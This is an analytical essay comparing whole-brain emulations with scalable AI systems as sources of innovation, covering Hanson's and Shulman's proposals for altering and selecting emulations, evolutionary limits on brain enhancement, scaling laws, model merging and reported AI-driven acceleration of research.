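| Size of the change, as a share of the distance to the best design | Chance that it helps, with 100 traits | Chance that it helps, with 10,000 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46% | 16% |
| 6% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 16% | practically zero |

Large random changes to a complicated system almost never help, but very small ones help fairly often, though each achieves little. A random change is also more likely to help when the system is further from its optimum, so a brain poorly suited to its new job should be easier to improve than one that already suits it.

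### Small adjustments and unneeded parts

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that people will understand brains too poorly to reorganise emulations beyond "a limited set of tweaks", but his scenario includes about 1,000 useful ones. Operators might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, or weaken a worker's interest in art, sex or raising children. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human ability completely. He expects features to last longest if they support social life, embody shared standards, or are common to humans and most other mammals.

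Hanson is bolder about removing parts. In *General Evolvable Brains*, he suggests that for many jobs operators might cut 50 to 90 per cent of the brain's modules before performance suffered much. He reasons that evolution finds improvements more easily in systems that have more parts than they need. In one computer model of evolving circuits, four logic gates can produce any of the required results, but blind search works well only with sixteen. If the brain evolved in a similar way, it contains many more modules than any single task needs.

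If hardware costs fell in proportion, removing 90 per cent of an emulated brain would let ten workers run for the cost of one. That would be a valuable saving, but it would be a one-time gain of a little over three doublings, since nobody could repeat it on the same brain.

The figure of 50 to 90 per cent is a guess. Hanson points out that people can lose half a brain without performing much worse. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children later walk and talk. But their brains reorganise over years of growth, and many have lasting disabilities. An employer would want to remove parts of a trained adult's emulated brain and have it work again immediately.

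It may also be hard to remove only what a job doesn't need. A commenter on Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* imagines a helpline worker that takes no offence however much callers swear. The worker would still need to recognise when a caller was angry. Nobody knows whether an operator could remove the hurt feelings and leave that understanding intact, since a person may use some of the same brain circuits for both.

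Hanson's reasoning about spare parts also counts against his modest expectations for improvement. He contrasts the brain, which has spare parts, with the skeleton, which adapts slowly because it has no spare bones to put to new uses. If blind search works well in the brain, random changes to emulations should produce improvements more often than the comparison with old software suggests.

### Shulman's superorganisms

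Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes how such a search might work. Most of his methods involve making many copies of an emulation and deleting nearly all of them, so it matters that the emulations are willing to be deleted. He calls groups of these self-sacrificing emulations superorganisms.

The simplest method is to save an emulation regularly, find the moment at which it worked best, and start a copy from that moment for every short task. This leaves the brain unaltered, and no worker is ever tired or bored. Shulman thinks the method might multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than about an hour, but he describes it as something like a one-time gain.

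Shulman expects more from repeatedly testing thousands or millions of copies and keeping the best, because the results accumulate. An operator could use this method to compare ways of teaching, or alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Since the operator can restore the original at any time, a failure wastes only the computing time spent on it.

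Suppose one alteration in 10,000 raises a researcher's output by 1 per cent and the rest do nothing or cause harm. Seventy such improvements in a row would double the output. But a 1 per cent gain is difficult to detect if an emulation's test score varies by about 10 per cent from one test to the next. If 10,000 altered copies each took one test, the top scorers would mostly be lucky. Testing each alteration 2,500 times would reduce the random error to 0.2 per cent, enough to pick out the real improvement, but it would take 25 million tests.

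If each test lasts a subjective day, hardware that can run a billion emulations at human speed could find all seventy improvements in less than two days. If each test lasts a subjective year, the search takes 21 months, though an operator could save much of that time by dropping obvious failures early. The speed of breeding therefore depends greatly on how long it takes to recognize a better mind. A few hours might be enough to measure arithmetic or memory, but the ability to choose a good research topic, or a slowly developing mental illness, may take years to detect.

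The calculation also assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements and that these will still work when combined. Two changes that each help on their own may do harm together, as can happen when separately learned skills are merged.

Operators might not have to rely on chance for long. A contributor to *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* notes that they could make any simulated neuron fire at any moment, change how strongly it responds to each chemical signal, and run billions of these experiments cheaply. The results should gradually show what different parts of the brain do, so that engineers could choose their changes. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson himself expects emulations to be more successful than humans at taking emulated brains apart and modifying them.

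Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* is mostly about whether shared values would bring the advantages Shulman claims. He thinks contracts could achieve most of the same coordination, because an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He also warns that using short-lived copies of one central mind could greatly reduce innovation, because the mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. This is a good objection to relying on a single mind, but an operator could breed several separate lines, as farmers do with animals.

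A more serious problem is that Shulman's method treats failures as cheap because it counts only the cost of hardware. If emulations can suffer, finding each useful alteration might mean damaging thousands of minds. Many people would refuse to take part in such experiments, and governments might ban them. Shulman expects competition between countries to weaken these bans, just as Hanson expects it to weaken other regulations. Shulman also fears that competition would make firms adopt alterations that raised output even if they made insanity or a change of values more likely.

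### What operators would have to choose from

People often use "selection" for three different things an operator could do, and only one of them changes how a brain is built.

| The operator chooses among | Where the differences come from | How far selection can go |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people | Genes and upbringing | As far as the best person available |
| Differently trained copies | Lessons and experience | As far as that brain can learn |
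| Altered brains | Changes to the emulation itself | No known limit, but most changes do harm |

Choosing whom to scan could have large effects, but it adds no new variation. If an ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of eight billion a little over 6. Once that person has been scanned, the gains stop until someone better is born. Caplan, writing for Econlib, thinks employers would choose robot-like people, so emulations would be only modestly different from other AI. But such people already exist, so choosing them would make their kind of mind more common without producing a new kind.

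Training copies differently creates something new, because the copies end up with knowledge and habits that nobody had before. If the results of a training course are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average, the best of 1,000 copies will be about 32 per cent better than average. Repeating the process should bring smaller gains as the emulation ages and approaches the limit of what its brain can learn. A better teaching method stays useful for longer, since an operator can use it on a young copy and perhaps on copies of other people.

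Only altering the brain could raise the limit itself. The argument that emulations only add more of the same minds is therefore compatible with the first two rows of the table, but it would fail if breeders made much progress with the third.

### Whether evolution has already found the simple improvements

Natural selection has acted on changes to the brain for hundreds of millions of years. If a small change could make people much cleverer without a disadvantage, natural selection should already have made it common. Yudkowsky stated this as Algernon's law, which *What is Algernon’s Law?* quotes as "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage".

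Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, take the argument seriously because attempts to improve complex evolved systems that nobody understands well often fail or backfire. But they allow exceptions. According to the summary in *Evolution heuristic*, an improvement may still be possible if conditions have changed since the brain evolved, if people want something that evolution did not favour, or if technology can make a change that natural selection could not. An emulation could benefit from all three.

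Two limits on the size of human brains would not apply to emulations. A human brain uses about a fifth of the energy that the body needs at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A brain too large for our ancestors to feed or give birth to might therefore be practical as an emulation. But extra neurons would still need hardware. If a brain with 20 per cent more neurons costs 20 per cent more to run, an employer gains only if the larger brain does over 20 per cent more work, or if it can solve problems that no number of ordinary copies could solve.

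Employers would also want different traits from those evolution favoured. Natural selection probably preserved jealousy, boredom and an interest in children because they helped people leave descendants, but an employer might consider them all a waste of computing time. Many of the changes Hanson predicts would suit employers in this way, making emulations more willing to work or cheaper to run, but not necessarily more inventive. Removing boredom might even make a researcher less likely to abandon a hopeless idea.

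Technology could also make changes that evolution could not. Evolution can rarely pass through a much worse design on the way to a better one, whereas an operator can make ten changes at once even if any nine of them alone would be disastrous. Evolution also could not connect a brain directly to a calculator. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a new brain region that would perceive the structure of computer code as directly as we see shapes and colours. This could be a great advantage in software research, but finding it by chance seems hopeless. Someone would have to design it, which would require much of the understanding that would make emulation unnecessary.

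The argument from evolution also doesn't cover improvements that are neither simple nor large. A thousand changes that each help by a tenth of a per cent could easily have escaped natural selection, because in a small population chance matters more than such small advantages. Hanson uses the argument against Shulman's proposal to make emulations more loyal. He says evolution has long favoured people who work well in loyal teams, so increasing loyalty further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. This is plausible for a brain with a fixed size and energy supply, but less so for one that an operator can enlarge.

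### Evidence from real and simulated brains

Genetic studies have found many small influences on thinking and no simple large one. In 2018, James Lee and colleagues studied about 1.1 million people and found 1,271 genetic variants linked to how long people stay in education. A typical variant was associated with less than two weeks of extra schooling. A score combining the effects of variants across the genome accounted for 7 to 10 per cent of the differences in performance on cognitive tests, though some of that share probably reflects family circumstances.

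This agrees with Algernon's law, but it also suggests that many small changes could add up to a large improvement. Suppose an ability depends on 1,000 variants, each with two equally common versions, and all with equally large effects. The average person has 500 of the better versions, and the standard deviation is about 16. Changing 50 variants for the better would lift an average person by more than three standard deviations, into the top 0.1 per cent. In reality, the effects might not simply add up, and improving one ability could harm another.

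The operator of an emulation couldn't use these variants directly, because genes affect intelligence largely by guiding how a brain grows, and an emulation starts with a fully grown brain. To imitate a variant, the operator would have to know how it changes the finished wiring. The alternative is to select existing people who have an unusually good combination of variants and emulate them.

A single genetic change can sometimes have a clear effect in animals. In 1999, Joe Tsien's group at Princeton made one gene more active in mice. The gene affects a receptor that neurons use in learning, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. In 2001, another group found that mice with this alteration also suffered more persistent pain after an injury. That drawback may explain why the change did not evolve, but the operator of an emulation could perhaps keep the better memory and switch off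 the pain.

The evidence from brain size is weaker. Sotala notes that bigger brains go with higher intelligence in rats, in humans and across species, and suggests that adding parallel computing power might make a digital mind more intelligent. Among humans, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) put the correlation between brain volume and IQ at about 0.24. Even if size caused all of this correlation, a person whose brain was one standard deviation larger, or roughly 10 per cent, would gain less than four IQ points. That person's brain would also have developed at the larger size, whereas neurons added to an adult emulation would have to be connected to a network that already works. Nobody has done this with any brain on a useful scale.

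Attempts to improve healthy adult brains from outside have achieved little so far. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled many experiments and found no reliable benefit to thinking from a single session of weak direct current through the scalp. Shrey Grover and colleagues had more success in 2022 with alternating current, which improved older people's recall of word lists for at least a month after four daily sessions. But memory declines with age, so the treatment may have restored an ability instead of raising it above its natural level. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement* offers iodine supplements and coffee as proof that simple improvements exist. But iodine corrects a deficiency that a well-maintained emulation wouldn't have, and coffee mostly keeps people alert.

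These experiments affect millions of neurons at once, and the researchers often don't know exactly which ones. An emulation's operator could change a single connection and measure the result exactly, so the failure of crude methods is only weak evidence that precise ones would fail.

Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and colleagues (2020) tried something like breeding on a very small simulated circuit, a model of the neurons that the worm *C. elegans* uses to back away from a touch. They left the wiring unchanged but repeatedly changed the settings at random, keeping the changes that improved performance on a new task. The circuit learned to control several simulated machines and to park a small robot, in some cases better than standard artificial networks.

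This is the best direct evidence that variation and selection can improve a copied nervous system. However, the circuit has only a few neurons, each test is quick, and the search could make it good at a new task without preserving anything it did before. Breeders of human emulations would need to improve one ability while keeping thousands of others. The Berkeley fly-brain model is much larger, but the group that built it switched neurons on and off to learn what they do, not to produce a more capable fly.

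This evidence suggests that Hanson is right to expect only limited improvements at first, but it gives little reason to think they would stop there. Operators would learn how the brain works as they struggled to find the first thousand tweaks.

### When an altered emulation becomes something else

If breeders did succeed, the result might no longer count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulations from simulations, which only imitate what a brain produces. In their example, a model built from someone's diary is asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, and it would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would use the brain's actual memory of the event, or report that it had none. They also count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons.

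By that standard, Hanson's trimmed worker is not a whole-brain emulation, because he would remove at least half of its brain modules. Yet it might still remember its childhood and do its old job. *Biological superintelligence* uses a looser test, which puts a mind in the same class if its overall architecture closely resembles a human brain's. An emulation with many added neurons would still count, however clever it became.

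A contributor to *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* draws the line much earlier. He calls an emulation "neuromorphic", or brain-inspired, once engineers have altered it enough, and argues that employers would make such alterations almost immediately, so there would never be an economy of whole-brain emulations. His argument depends partly on a prediction that useful alterations will be easy to find, which the evidence doesn't support. It also depends on how he defines an emulation. If a worker stops being an emulation when its boredom is removed, the age of emulations could end in its first week with the same workers still doing the work.

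For judging innovation, it is more useful to ask whether the altered mind still depends on structure that came from a scanned brain and that nobody knows how to design. A researcher bred through seventy small improvements would still depend on it, because nearly all of its abilities would come from the person scanned. Its discoveries would count as gains from emulation, even if that person would no longer recognise it. If engineers instead built a machine from principles they had learned by studying emulations, its discoveries would count as gains from a successor to emulation.

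Many minds would fall between emulations and designed AI, such as an emulated brain with a designed region for reading code. As engineers replaced more of the scanned parts with parts they understood, the mind would gradually become a designed AI, perhaps without any single step that marked the end of the emulation era.

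## How artificial minds that can be scaled up compare

A scalable artificial mind is a designed AI whose developers can make it more capable by making it larger, training it on different material or changing its structure. They have no scanned brain to preserve, so they can make these changes freely and start again if the result disappoints them. Today's large language models are the clearest examples, though they can't yet do everything that a human researcher does.

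| Property | Emulations | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each copy starts with all the original's skills | The same |
| Speed | As fast as the hardware allows | The same |
| Size | Fixed by the scanned brain, unless someone learns to add working neurons | Developers choose it before training |
| Training anew | An operator can return to any saved state, but not to a time before the scan | Developers can start from nothing with new data or methods |
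| Variation in design | Changes to a structure that nobody fully understands | Any design that a computer can train |
| Recombination | Teaching and teamwork; nobody knows how to merge two brains | Shared training, and merging of related models |
| Variety of minds | As varied as the people scanned | Many possible designs, but today's models give similar answers |

### Copying, speed and cost

A company that has trained one good AI programmer can run as many copies as its hardware allows, just as a firm could copy Hanson's emulated lawyer. Both kinds of mind could also run faster than people. Sotala points out that a mind only 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thought every year.

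AI would probably need less hardware per worker than emulations, because emulations have to reproduce the parts of a brain. Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 calculations per second for an emulation at human speed, compared with 10^11 or 10^14 for a designed mind. The figures for a designed mind are guesses from the 1990s, so nobody knows how large the gap is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a million tokens (pieces of words) from a leading model cost $20 in late 2022, and that less than three years later the same number from a better model cost about $0.04. They estimate that running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper each year, and that the hardware available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year. The number of AI workers at that level could therefore grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows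 by less than 5 per cent. Emulations would benefit from the extra hardware, but much of the fall in cost came from better models, which copying a brain doesn't provide.

The comparison with human research is somewhat unfair, because it counts improvements in AI's hardware and software but not in the tools people use. The trends also depend on investment, which would probably fall if progress slowed.

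### Making a mind larger

A language model contains billions of parameters, adjustable numbers that play roughly the role of the strengths of connections in a brain. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the prediction error roughly followed

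error = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

They tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the text. The equation gives an error of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored about 67 per cent and Gopher 60 per cent.

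The equation also shows how quickly returns diminish. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes about 100 times the computing and, for a model like Chinchilla, halves the part of the error that training can remove. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that somewhat different constants fit the data better, but returns still diminish in their version. Lower prediction error also does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

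Even so, scaling has produced minds that can do new things. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective computing (computing adjusted for better training methods) as GPT-2, released about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law, which a million copies of GPT-2 could not have done. Copying an emulation a million times would similarly produce more work from the same kind of mind, so the ability to make a larger mind is a real advantage of AI.

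MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the computing used in the largest training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before running into power shortages and other limits. Scaling by hardware alone therefore also gives a temporary advantage, unless researchers keep finding better methods.

### Pooling what many instances learn

AI developers can already avoid the problem of the two factories. During training, thousands of instances of a model can process different examples at once. Each computes how the parameters should change to improve its own result, and the system combines these changes and applies them to the shared model. If one instance trains on casting and another on cooling, every later copy starts with what both learned.

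OpenAI used this method to train OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2. Over ten months, its instances played about 45,000 years of games against each other, and in 2019 it beat the world champions. No single emulation could live through that much practice without its mind becoming inflexible. But Dota 2 is a simulated game with a clear winner, while most research gives slower and less certain feedback. OpenAI also restricted the match to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

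The instances don't have to constantly share what they learn. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues had eight groups of machines each train a copy of a small language model and combine their changes only every 500 steps. The resulting model performed as well as one trained with constant sharing, though the groups communicated 500 times less. This resembles the idea of merging emulations every subjective day. But the method relied on frequent merging and a common goal, so it doesn't show that copies could spend years in different jobs and then merge.

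Pooling experience resembles what culture did for our ancestors. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes how most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so species improve mainly through slow genetic change. If a human brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of them, each generation passes on over 100,000. On this account, our ancestors advanced quickly because they stopped losing so much of what they learned.

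The essay argues that AI developers have no comparable waste left to recover. They train each new model from scratch, but each training run uses so much more computing than the last that the earlier runs hardly matter. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training computing that MacAskill and Moorhouse report, one year's largest run uses more than three times as much computing as all the previous years' largest runs together, so reusing those earlier runs perfectly would add less than 30 per cent.

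But this calculation counts only training, where AI systems pool experience much better than they do in ordinary work. A model instance that spends hours learning about a company's software normally loses that knowledge when the session ends, unless it leaves notes or the developer trains a later model on a record of the session. In this respect it resembles Hanson's emulated workers who exist for an hour.

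### Merging trained models

Developers can also combine models after training. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of an image-recognition model on different tasks, then added the resulting changes to the original model. For pairs of tasks, the merged model was on average about 99 per cent as accurate as the separate copies trained on each task. An operator might try the same formula to merge two copies of an emulated brain.

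Combining more skills was harder. In 2023, Prateek Yadav and colleagues tested a better method on eight image-recognition tasks. It ignores each specialist model's smallest changes, and when the models' changes to a parameter go in opposite directions, it picks one direction.

| How the eight skills were learned or combined | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight separate specialists | 90.5% |
| One model trained on all eight tasks together | 88.9% |
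| Specialists merged by the better method | 73.6% |
| Specialists merged by simple averaging | 65.8% |

Merging saves training, but in this test it produced a much worse model than training one model on everything. Merging works best when the models began as copies. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed that software could sometimes match up the artificial neurons of two networks trained separately from different starting points. This worked well for some very wide networks and less well for narrower ones. Real neurons are far more complicated, so the result is only slightly encouraging for merging different people's brains.

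In 2024, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to decide how to merge models. They started with a model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at mathematics in English, all descended from the same base model. The search tried different mixtures of their parameters, tested each mixture on mathematics problems in Japanese and used the best results to choose the next mixtures. On a separate test of 250 problems, the three original models solved 9.6, 18.4 and 30 per cent. The best model made by mixing parameters solved 52 per cent, and a version with its layers also rearranged solved 55.2 per cent.

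An answer counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so the English models lost points for language as well as mathematics. The experiment therefore doesn't show that merging produced a model that was better at mathematics. But merging did combine two separately learned skills in one mind, which copying a factory's workers can't do.

### Programs that vary and select

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It is designed to improve algorithms, including ones for training the models it runs on. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which proposes changes. An automatic test then scores each new program. Programs that score well join the collection, where later attempts can build on them or combine their ideas.

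DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Inside Google, it improved data-centre scheduling enough to recover 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power and shortened the training of Gemini models by 1 per cent.

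DeepMind reported these results itself, though other mathematicians could check the mathematical ones. They show that a machine can both create variations and select among them. Still, a 1 per cent saving is a small level effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year, so the saving equals about three days of progress at that rate.

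The search also needs a test that a computer can run many times, which is much easier to provide for a program than for an altered emulation.

### Whether AI has sped up research

AI systems can now do much longer tasks. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that in 2022 the best systems succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 30 seconds. By 2026 they did so on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, a 1,440-fold increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that AI systems reproduced the results of about 20 per cent of the published papers in one test in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. The test supplies the code and data behind each paper, so it measures the ability to repeat research but not to choose a question worth asking.

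The companies also measure how much AI contributes to their own research. All the results in the next table are self-reported. Anthropic's come from a summary by gentic.news, and OpenAI's figure comes from eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output with its model Mythos Preview, as 130 research staff estimated it in March 2026 | About 4 times as much (median) |
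| Anthropic | How often the best model chose a better next step in research than a person did | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Success on its hardest open-ended tasks | 76% in May 2026, a rise of 50 points |
| OpenAI | Days of work by AI agents for each human working day | 3.1 |

None of these figures measures how fast discoveries arrive. eWeek points out that 3.1 days of agent work shows how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on a staff survey.

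In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. eWeek reports that people at OpenAI still decide what needs to be done, and that several agents then work on separate parts of it. The company also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

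AI research has bottlenecks of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the new bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI model Claude wrote more of the code. Amdahl's law gives the effect of such a bottleneck:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *n*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that gets faster and *n* is how many times faster it gets. If half the work goes four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Two-thirds of the work would have to go four times as fast for the whole project to go twice as fast.

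AI could greatly speed up AI research without causing runaway growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each round of using better AI to produce better AI takes. If each round takes four months and doubles ability, growth is fast but steady. If rounds still take four months but multiply ability by 2, then 4, then 8, growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite at a particular date. It does so only if the rounds shrink quickly towards zero length, for example from four months to two and then one. This condition is hard to meet because training runs, experiments and new chips all take time.

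OpenAI takes the acceleration seriously. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. His warning suggests that the company believes its own figures, but it doesn't show that they are correct. The evidence so far suggests that AI has changed how some researchers spend their days, but nobody has shown a lasting jump in the pace of discovery.

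### What emulations would bring

An emulation of a good scientist would already have skills that AI developers are still trying to produce. The most important may be research judgement, or knowing which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. gentic.news reports that Anthropic regards this as the remaining human advantage, although its best model already chose the better next step more often than people did. The advantage therefore seems to be shrinking, but it is still real, because choosing a next step is easier than choosing the question, which people at OpenAI still do themselves.

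People also learn from far less material than language models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla trained on about ten thousand times as much text. The difference matters little in programming, where examples are plentiful, but it could matter a great deal in a new field with only a dozen experiments.

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples within a session. Keeping what they learn is harder, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists this "continual learning" among the challenges people were debating. Its sequel, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. Good notes and long sessions may therefore make up for much of the weakness. An emulation would remember its work as people do, without needing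 these aids.

Tacit skill is knowledge that a person can use but not fully put into words, such as a machinist's ability to hear that something is wrong with a lathe. Much of it never appears in the text that language models learn from. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that people are still needed for jobs such as judging how a new robot prototype performs, because these depend on recognising objects flexibly in real time. An emulated machinist would already have the skill, but would need a body good enough to use it.

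Robots can learn some physical skills by pooling their practice. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had up to 14 robot arms make more than 800,000 attempts at picking up objects, and trained one network on all of them. Picking up objects is much simpler than most skilled trades, so emulations would probably keep their advantage over other artificial minds longest in physical skill.

Emulations might also be more varied than AI systems. The leading AI companies use similar methods and training data, and their models often give similar answers, though developers could in principle build very different minds. Emulations of a thousand carefully chosen people might disagree more usefully than a dozen AI models.

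### Whether AI is also only more cognitive labour

The argument that emulations would only add more minds applies in much the same way to AI. An AI researcher reads papers, proposes ideas and tests them, as people already do. MacAskill and Moorhouse make their case for faster progress largely by counting AI as extra research labour, though they add that smarter models could be worth more than a larger number of equally smart ones. If machines could do all of the research, the growth equation for ideas implies that a 25-fold yearly increase in research labour would nearly triple the level of technology each year. That rate is so extreme that other limits would almost certainly keep progress below it.

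Physical work is the most obvious limit. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, a guest describes a model she built with Konrad Kording that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In the model, output levels off even if AI grows indefinitely. Emulations would face the same limit, and robots would relax it equally for AI and emulations.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable for advanced economies. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article on weak links, notes that American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak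 links. He finished the article before taking a job at Anthropic.

Growth of 5 per cent would be a great change for the countries concerned, but the economy would still take about 14 years to double. By Hanson's test, AI would then be one more useful technology, not a meta-innovation. AI might still have changed how innovation works, because a new method could exist for decades before other tasks stopped limiting its effect, but it is not yet a proven example of the jump that emulations would fail to produce.

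Hanson now groups AI with emulations. In *AI is Acceleration*, an early 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that most of the problems people have with AI are problems with the future, which AI might bring sooner. He thinks recent events have taught us little new about AI's social effects. Since people could make more AIs and emulations very quickly, he expects wages to fall to the cost of running an AI once AIs can replace nearly all human labour. His older work on emulations describes the same mechanism, which doesn't depend on whether the copied worker came from a brain scan.

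In replies to readers, he says he made no claim about when AI will reach human level or when emulations will become feasible. An older, undated answer in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* put human-level AI at around 2150, with "astronomical" economic growth afterwards.

The word "acceleration" could mean either a level effect or a growth-rate effect, so it is unclear whether he expects AI to begin a new era in his sense.
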